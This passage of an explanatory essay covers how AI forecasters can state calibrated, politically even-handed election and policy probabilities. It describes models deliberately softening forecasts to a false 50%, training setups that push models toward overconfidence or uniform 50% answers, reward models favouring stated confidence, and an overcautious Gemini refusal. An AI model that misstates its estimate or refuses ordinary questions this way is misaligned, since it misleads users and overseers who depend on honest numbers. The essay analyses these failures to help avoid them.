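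The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the survey experiment showed people to be underconfident. The paper contains some evidence for this, although Gelman's *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?* (2020) found none. People told that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at only 69.9% on average. They underestimated the probability but overestimated the margin, so each side was right about one of the two quantities.

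Whether lower turnout would change the winner depends on who stays home. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the leading and trailing teams reacted differently, and an equal drop on both sides would leave the vote shares unchanged. The table shows a worst case, in which only the leader's supporters respond and all of them see the forecast. The assumed turnout without a forecast is 60%, and the assumed standard error on the leader's support is 2 points, as in one of Gelman's examples. The third column uses the effect from the game, and the last uses the 0.8-point limit from the postcard experiment.

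| Leader's support | Chance of winning | Leader's vote share, effect from the game | Leader's vote share, 0.8-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 69% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| 52% | 84% | 49.5% | 51.7% |
| 55% | 99% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

If the effect were as large as in the game, a forecast could make a candidate with a narrow lead lose, but not one with 55% support. The smaller effect changes none of the results. Even with the larger effect, a candidate who started with 52% would still have 51.8% if only a tenth of their supporters saw the forecast.

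A developer who takes the risk to turnout seriously has a reason to withhold a probability, but not to say 50%. A false 50% also affects turnout, because it makes people think the race is closer than it is. Giving only the projected vote share can mislead people in the same way. People who saw a projected vote share of 55% put the candidate's chance of winning at 59.6%, when the right figure was 87%.

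### Reach, bias and badly defined questions

A chatbot's forecast could reach far more people than a newspaper column. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how models discuss politics, estimates that models probably reach billions of people, and Hall and his coauthors estimate from a survey that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. One widely read number can also mislead other forecasters. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live House forecast wrongly jumped to a 60% chance of a Republican win. Westwood and colleagues describe how the odds on the betting site PredictIt followed, rising above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose.

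But a model with that reach would spread a false 50% just as widely. FiveThirtyEight fixed its forecast by changing the method to wait for firmer information, which is a better response to a large audience than moving the number toward 50%. Withholding forecasts can also do harm. In *Why forecast elections?*, Morris (2019) warns that if mainstream outlets don't make or cover good forecasts, bad ones will take their place.

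A third argument for softening is that a model's errors may favor one party, so confident forecasts would spread its bias. Softening is a poor remedy, though. The model in the earlier example adds 1 to the log-odds of every Democratic victory, so when a candidate's true chance is 85%, it gives 94% for a Democrat and 68% for a Republican. Halving the log-odds of both forecasts gives 80% and 59%. The candidates still get very different numbers for equally strong positions, and the Republican's is even further from the truth. A developer who knows that a model is biased should correct the bias. If the bias could be large and nobody has measured it, the model should disclose that or decline to give a number.

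Some questions are also too vague to score. "Will the new government be a disaster?" has no agreed answer even after the fact, so a model can reasonably decline to give a probability. It can offer to forecast something specific instead, such as whether unemployment will exceed 6% by a certain date.

### What a softened number does to the people who use it

Suppose a company will lose $100,000 if control of the House changes, unless it first spends $70,000 rewriting its contracts. If the evidence supports an 85% chance of a change, the expected loss from waiting is $85,000, so the company should rewrite them. If a model gives a 60% chance instead, the expected loss appears to be $60,000, so the company waits and is $15,000 worse off on average.

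Readers may themselves move the number even closer to 50%, as the people who turned 87% into 69.9% did. If they shrank the log-odds of every forecast in the same proportion, they would read a stated 85% as about 68% and a stated 60% as about 54%.

Softening isn't politically neutral either, because it always helps whoever is behind. In August 2026, saying 50% for both chambers would have lowered the Democrats' stated chances by 35 points in the House and 5 in the Senate. The same rule would have hurt Republicans in a year when they led. Hall argues against this kind of false balance in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* (2026), saying that a model should be decisive when the evidence clearly points one way. He also warns that some models put so much emphasis on presenting every side that users may not learn what is happening. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he gives an example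 from February 2024, when Gemini would not say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes.

A strategic 50% also makes the model's honest forecasts less useful, because users can't tell which are sincere. Say a model gives 50% on 100 election questions, when the evidence is evenly balanced on 40 of them, supports 85% on 30 and supports 15% on the other 30. About half the events will happen, so the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated. But a campaign that used them to find close races would spend more than half its money on races that aren't close. Users who learn of the practice will also wonder whether a 60% is sincere or a softened 85%, and if they correct for softening, they will distort the honest forecasts.

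### Declining openly

When a model declines to forecast, the user knows to look elsewhere for a number. If it instead gives 50% when its evidence supports 85%, the user is left with a false belief and no reason to keep looking. Researchers can also exclude refusals from a calibration record, but they can't tell a false 50% from one that reflects the model's evidence.

Open refusals can still mislead if they depend on the answer. If a model declined only when Democrats were ahead, the forecasts users saw would favor Republicans. If it declined whenever either party's chance passed 80%, a refusal would reveal that the race was lopsided. The decision to refuse should therefore depend on the kind of question and the timing, and the developer should make it before anyone knows what the model would forecast. The stated reason must also be true. "I don't forecast elections while people are voting"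 is honest if that is the policy, but "this race is too close to call" is a false forecast if the model has evidence of a clear leader.

A model can also give a less precise number without misstating anything. If its estimate is 85% but the last digit is unreliable, it can give "80 to 90%" or "about five chances in six". The range is honest because it is centered on the model's estimate, while "50 to 60%" would understate it. People in the advice experiments accepted ranges.

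### A close race, a lopsided race and a disputed policy

FiftyPlusOne gives Democrats a 55% chance of winning the Senate, which is an example of a close race. Rounding that to 50% would add only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. There is also little reason to withhold the number, because a forecast this close to even is unlikely to convince anyone that their vote doesn't matter. The same forecaster's 85% for the House shows that the 55% isn't evasive, and a model that softened its House forecast would lose that evidence.

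Softening a forecast hurts accuracy most in a lopsided race. The case for withholding a forecast is strongest on election day, when the outcome may be nearly certain and people can still vote. The French exit-poll result suggests that a forecast could have a large effect on turnout that day, so a developer might reasonably pause all election forecasts until the polls close, whichever party is ahead. The evidence that a forecast in August affects turnout is much weaker, and people have more use for the forecast then.

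The economic effect of a disputed policy, such as a new tariff, is the hardest case because one question can combine a forecast, a causal claim and a value judgment. A model can give a probability that consumer prices will rise by more than 4% over the next year, and that forecast can be scored against the outcome. An estimate of how much of the increase the tariff caused is harder to score, because nobody will observe the same year without the tariff. For the causal claim, the model can report the direction of the effect that research supports and the range of published estimates, and state that it has no track record on such claims. Whether the tariff is good for the country also depends on values, so the model can decline to give a number for that.

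Taking the midpoint between the parties' views would be a poor substitute for this research. Comerford and Soll (2025) note that people's politics often predict what they say about the economy. In the 2020 survey, supporters of both parties expected the economy to do fairly well if their candidate won and possibly very badly if he lost. The midpoint between two such guesses is weak evidence of what a tariff would do.

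A model that reports the research accurately may still look partisan. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* re-examines a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. That share fell to 15.8% when the retest dropped the Post's questions about fringe positions and its instructions, which included a 30-word limit. The article also criticizes the Post's scoring for treating skepticism about tariffs as left-leaning, although there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm and most Republicans used to cite it. A model trained to look balanced on such a test could learn to give a 50% probability that a policy is harmful even when most of the evidence indicates that it is.

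## How can a model stay calibrated without favouring a side?

A model can be both calibrated and politically even-handed if the method that sets its probabilities doesn't depend on which party would benefit. Developers can aim for this by correcting the model's probabilities after it gives them or by changing how they train it. Both approaches can fail, so developers also need tests that would detect a lean toward one party without rewarding a model for answering 50%.

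### One correction for both parties

The simplest correction is extremizing, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by the same factor. Alur and colleagues used √3, about 1.73. Because the log-odds of "no" are minus the log-odds of "yes", this moves both probabilities away from 50% by the same amount. The table shows the effect on a question and its mirror image, such as whether Democrats will win a two-party race and whether Republicans will.

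| Stated chance of "yes" | Corrected | Stated chance on the mirrored question | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 70% | 38% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 41% | 55% | 59% |

The two corrected probabilities still add up to 100%, and the correction raises 62% to 70% for Republicans and Democrats alike. It therefore favors neither party, however the question is worded.

An intercept, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of every "yes", would break this symmetry. Suppose the intercept is −0.5, the factor is 1, and a model gives Democrats 60% and Republicans 40%. The corrected probabilities are 47.6% and 28.8%, which add to only 76.4%. The correction lowers the probability of whichever party the question names, so if most questions ask whether Democrats will win, it works against Democrats. A developer could introduce this bias by accident, because a negative intercept improves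 the average score whenever the answer to most questions in the sample is "no".

The symmetric correction makes a forecast worse if it starts on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 62% but the model's forecast is 45%, as in the last row of the table. Moving the forecast to 41% raises the expected Brier penalty for the error from 0.029 to 0.042. Alur and colleagues found the largest gains on forecasts that started between 60% and 80% or between 20% and 40%, which were clearly on one side of 50% and more likely to be on the right side.

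Extremizing also magnifies any lean the model already has. The model in the earlier example adds 1 to the log-odds of every Democratic victory, so when a candidate's true chance of winning is 85%, it gives a Democrat 94% and a Republican 68%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises these to 99% and 78%. The gap between them in log-odds grows from 2 to about 3.5, even though the multiplier is the same for both parties. A developer should therefore measure and remove a lean before extremizing.

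### Why a correction may not transfer

A fitted factor measures how far off one forecaster's numbers were on one set of questions. On Kalshi, a few days before closing, political prices needed a factor of 1.83 and sports prices needed almost no correction. Applying 1.83 to a sports contract at 70 cents would raise it to about 83%, but about 71% of such contracts pay out. The error is larger if the forecasts were too extreme to begin with. In Nel's test, events that Claude Opus 4.5 put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, and a factor of √3 would have moved those forecasts to more than 99%.

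More flexible corrections can transfer even less well. Alur and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. Fitting it to other questions in the same test improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1097, but fitting it to Halawi and colleagues' older question set improved the score only to 0.1134. The fixed factor of √3, which they didn't fit to any questions, did better than both.

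Dai and colleagues built a correction that can vary with the question. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model (about a billion parameters) that reads the question and another model's forecast. It outputs a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 100% is, built from five beta distributions (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). The average of the curve is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the calibrator's uncertainty. A narrow curve around 50% means the event is close to a coin flip, while a wide one means its probability could be far from 50%, and a forecast of 50% alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

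The calibrator learns from a proper score on each question's outcome and from the spread of human forecasts, which it is trained to match. Dai and colleagues added the human forecasts because a single outcome can't show how wide the curve should be.

On 1,614 later questions, it improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and cut its calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. But 83% of the events didn't happen, so a forecaster who said 17% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.141, better than Claude's uncorrected forecasts. Much of the improvement could have come from learning that "no" is the usual answer.

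The test on 3,208 Kalshi questions is more informative because Dai and colleagues had trained the calibrator only on Metaculus and Polymarket. The subjects also differed, with politics making up more than half of the original set and finance more than half of the Kalshi set. The calibrator reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 0.097 to 0.059. A conventional correction with an intercept, also fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket, raised the error to 0.148.

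The calibrator can reproduce hedging if the human forecasts it learns from are hedged. When Dai and colleagues pulled those forecasts toward 50%, it was among the most damaging distortions they tried. The real human forecasts they used were accurate overall, but prediction-market prices on political questions tend to be compressed toward 50%, so the political part of the training data may be hedged.

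Using the calibrator also means losing the guarantee of symmetry. Because its input includes the question, it could learn to adjust forecasts about Democrats differently from forecasts about Republicans. This could correct a partisan bias in the original model, but it could also introduce a new one. A developer therefore has to test both the calibrator and the original model for bias.

### Training on what happened

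Developers can instead train the forecasting model itself on outcomes. After an event resolves, they reward each forecast with the negative of its Brier score, a proper scoring rule that treats both parties alike.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions would have let it memorize the answers. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 and its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The trained model's scores combine seven runs per question, but a version trained on only the Polymarket questions already scored 0.199 and 0.067, so most of the improvement came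 before the generated questions were added. Polymarket's prices had a much better Brier score of 0.151.

The training method can undermine a scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. Standard GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model write several forecasts for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The incentive can be lost because GRPO also divides each forecast's advantage (its score minus that average) by the spread of scores in the group.

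Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model makes two attempts at forecasting it, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.03. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores worse by 0.17. The honest 80% forecast scores better on average, because 0.2 × 0.17 is more than 0.8 × 0.03. But with only two attempts, dividing by the spread of the scores turns every advantage into +1 or −1, so the size of the difference no longer matters. Training then pushes the model toward the 90% forecast, because it scores better four times out of five.

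Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

Outcome training can also produce the opposite fault, noncommittal forecasts. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let them look things up in old versions of Wikipedia. The models settled on 50% for every question. This stage of training used no raters or neutrality rules, so a model can evidently become entirely noncommittal without them.

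Levy suggests that single outcomes were too noisy a signal for training on this scale. An experiment with school arithmetic supports that explanation. Levy took problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. A model rewarded for getting close to the true number answered correctly about 75% of the time. A model rewarded according to a simulated yes-or-no outcome with that chance was correct about 65% of the time, slightly less often than one rewarded only for using the correct format. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that dividing by the spread of scores weakened the outcome-based results. But the same step made the probabilities from Turtel and colleagues' model too extreme, so it doesn't readily explain a shift to 50%.

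Levy had more success training on market prices. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to match Polymarket's prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger but now old model. Its average cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch with the prices, fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude. This shows skill at predicting prices rather than events. Prices are a less noisy target than outcomes, but a model trained on them can learn the market's compression.

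Another problem with yes-or-no outcomes is that a model can earn a good reward without reasoning well, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize it. This could create a political lean, because hundreds of questions may depend on one election night. If one party beats its polls everywhere that night, the model could learn to overrate that party the next time. Training on several elections, with wins and surprises for both parties, would reduce this risk.

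Another difficulty is finding enough questions whose answers the model doesn't already know. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by having a model search for evidence on questions that are still open, then rewarding it once the outcomes are known. The drawback is having to wait for those outcomes, which takes longest for elections.

Improvements from outcome training don't always carry over to new questions either. Dai and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained this way. On questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, both had much lower calibration errors than the models they started from. On Kalshi, one model's error fell from 0.116 to 0.093, but the other's rose from 0.097 to 0.159. A developer can't assume that a model calibrated on one platform's questions will stay calibrated on another's, or on political questions.

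A much easier approach is to tell a model how its forecasts will be scored. A prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a project on training forecasting agents, includes a warning that overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" both lose points. The instruction is sensible and favors no party, but Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging in their system.

### Making confidence depend on the quality of the answer

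Preference training could also reward confidence more carefully. Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favor high stated confidence whether or not the answer is good, proposed removing the confidence score from an answer before the reward model sees it. They then adjust the reward with this formula:

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer alone, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is zero, an answer with a reward of 1 gets a total of 1.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 when it states 10%. An answer with a reward of −1 gets −1.8 at 90% confidence and −0.2 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the total only when the answer's reward is above the recent average.

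The method worked well on some questions with known answers. For Llama3-8B on commonsense questions, calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary preference training, and accuracy stayed at about 77%. But resolution, meaning how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve.

The formula is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in s, so when an answer's expected quality is even slightly above average, the reward is highest at complete confidence. The trained models evidently stopped short of complete confidence, but more training might bring them closer to it.

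For political forecasts, the larger problem is that the reward model scores answers before anyone knows what will happen. If it gives a high score to "the Democrats will win", the formula rewards the forecaster for giving that answer with high confidence. Since some reward models lean left, this method could produce biased probabilities. Replacing r with the actual outcome would remove that bias, but a developer who has the outcomes can use the Brier score, which also rewards honest probabilities.

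### Testing forecasts for even-handedness

The easiest test is to ask mirrored questions in separate conversations and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran this test and nine other logical checks on several models. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving two opposing parties 50% and 60% chances of winning. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the mirrored-question test 58% of the time on questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of the time on questions generated from news articles.

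A model that fails this test may be favoring whichever party the question names. But a model can pass and still lean toward one party. If it gives Democrats 94% and Republicans 6%, its answers are consistent, even if the evidence supports only 85% for Democrats.

It doesn't rule out noncommittal forecasts either. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the mirrored-question test and some of the others. Their definitions imply that such a forecaster passes seven of the ten tests. One of the three it fails concerns conditional probabilities. The chance that Democrats win both chambers must equal their chance of winning the House times their chance of winning the Senate if they win the House. Answering 50% to all three questions fails this test, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

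This check also tracked accuracy more closely. Across the models, failures on it correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the mirrored-question test. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Developers should therefore use these checks to find faults rather than train models to pass them.

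Developers can test for a political lean more directly by swapping party names. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* did this with motions from three parliaments and found that GPT-4o-mini was consistently biased against right-wing parties. To test forecasts, developers can use the invented races described earlier.

Neither test uses real outcomes. To check forecasts against outcomes, developers can sort resolved questions by which party would have welcomed a "yes", ideally before seeing any forecasts, and report calibration for each group. The table compares four imaginary models on two groups of equal size. In each group, the evidence supports a probability of 85% on half the questions and 15% on the other half. Average error is the mean stated probability minus the share of questions that resolved "yes".

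| Model | Change when party names are swapped | Average error, Democratic / Republican outcomes | Calibration slope in each group | Resolution | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 / 0 | None | 0 | 0.25 |
| Follows the evidence | 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.1275 |
| Says 60% for 85% and 40% for 15% | 0 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 | 0.1225 | 0.19 |
| Adds 1 to Democratic log-odds | 26 points | +13 / −13 points | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.147 |

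All four models pass the mirrored-question test, and the first three show no political bias on any measure. The model that always forecasts 50% looks as fair as the one that follows the evidence, and fairer than the one that leans toward Democrats, even though the leaning model's forecasts are far more accurate. The 50% model has a resolution of zero because its forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The softened forecasts in the third row still separate them, at 60% and 40%, so the softening shows up in the slope rather than in resolution. A report on political even-handedness should therefore include resolution and the slope along with the measures of bias.

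With 800 separate events like these in each group, the margin of error for a model that follows the evidence would be about 2.5 points for the average error and about 0.1 for the slope. These margins assume independent outcomes, but the results of races decided on the same night are correlated. If Republicans beat expectations across the country in one election, even an unbiased model will appear to lean toward Democrats in hundreds of races. The record needs to cover several elections before it can show a stable lean.

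### Presenting the number

How a model presents a forecast affects whether readers take it for an endorsement. A good answer gives the probability, the base rate, the main evidence, and what would change the estimate, but doesn't say whether the outcome would be good. In August 2026, for example, a model could have said that Democrats had about an 85% chance of winning the House, that the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, that Democrats were ahead in national polls, and that the chance would fall if their lead shrank. A reader who distrusts the 85% can check those reasons. If the user also asks whether a Democratic House would be good for the country, the model can treat that as a separate question about values.

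A model should use the same layout when Republicans are ahead. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models can add more caveats to one side's arguments than to the other's, so developers should compare both the wording and the numbers in forecasts that differ only in which party is ahead. A model that calls an 85% chance "likely" for one party and "possible" for the other slants the answer without changing the probability.

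Choosing words to fit a calibrated number would help prevent this. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that does so. They collected hedging phrases, placed each in a range of sentences, and had language models rate how confident the sentences sounded. The resulting dictionary links each phrase to a spread of perceived probabilities, since readers interpret words like "probably" differently. For a new answer, the system estimates the model's confidence and corrects it using past results. It then looks up the five phrases that fit best and has a language model rewrite the answer using them.

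On three sets of questions with known answers, the confidence expressed in the rewritten answers matched their accuracy better than in the originals, and calibration error fell by up to 58%. The rewritten answers were also better calibrated than answers from models simply told to express uncertainty. Rewriting was less effective when the model was given the corrected confidence without the dictionary, which suggests that models are not very good at choosing the right words for a probability by themselves.

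Yeh and colleagues didn't test forecasts, and they measured their results with three small language models instead of human readers. Their study therefore can't show whether Democrats and Republicans would understand "likely" in the same way when it describes the other party's victory. Printing the number beside the phrase would leave less room for different readings. The phrases also can't be more informative than the numbers they match, so if a model's estimate of 50% is wrong, the matching phrase will be wrong too.
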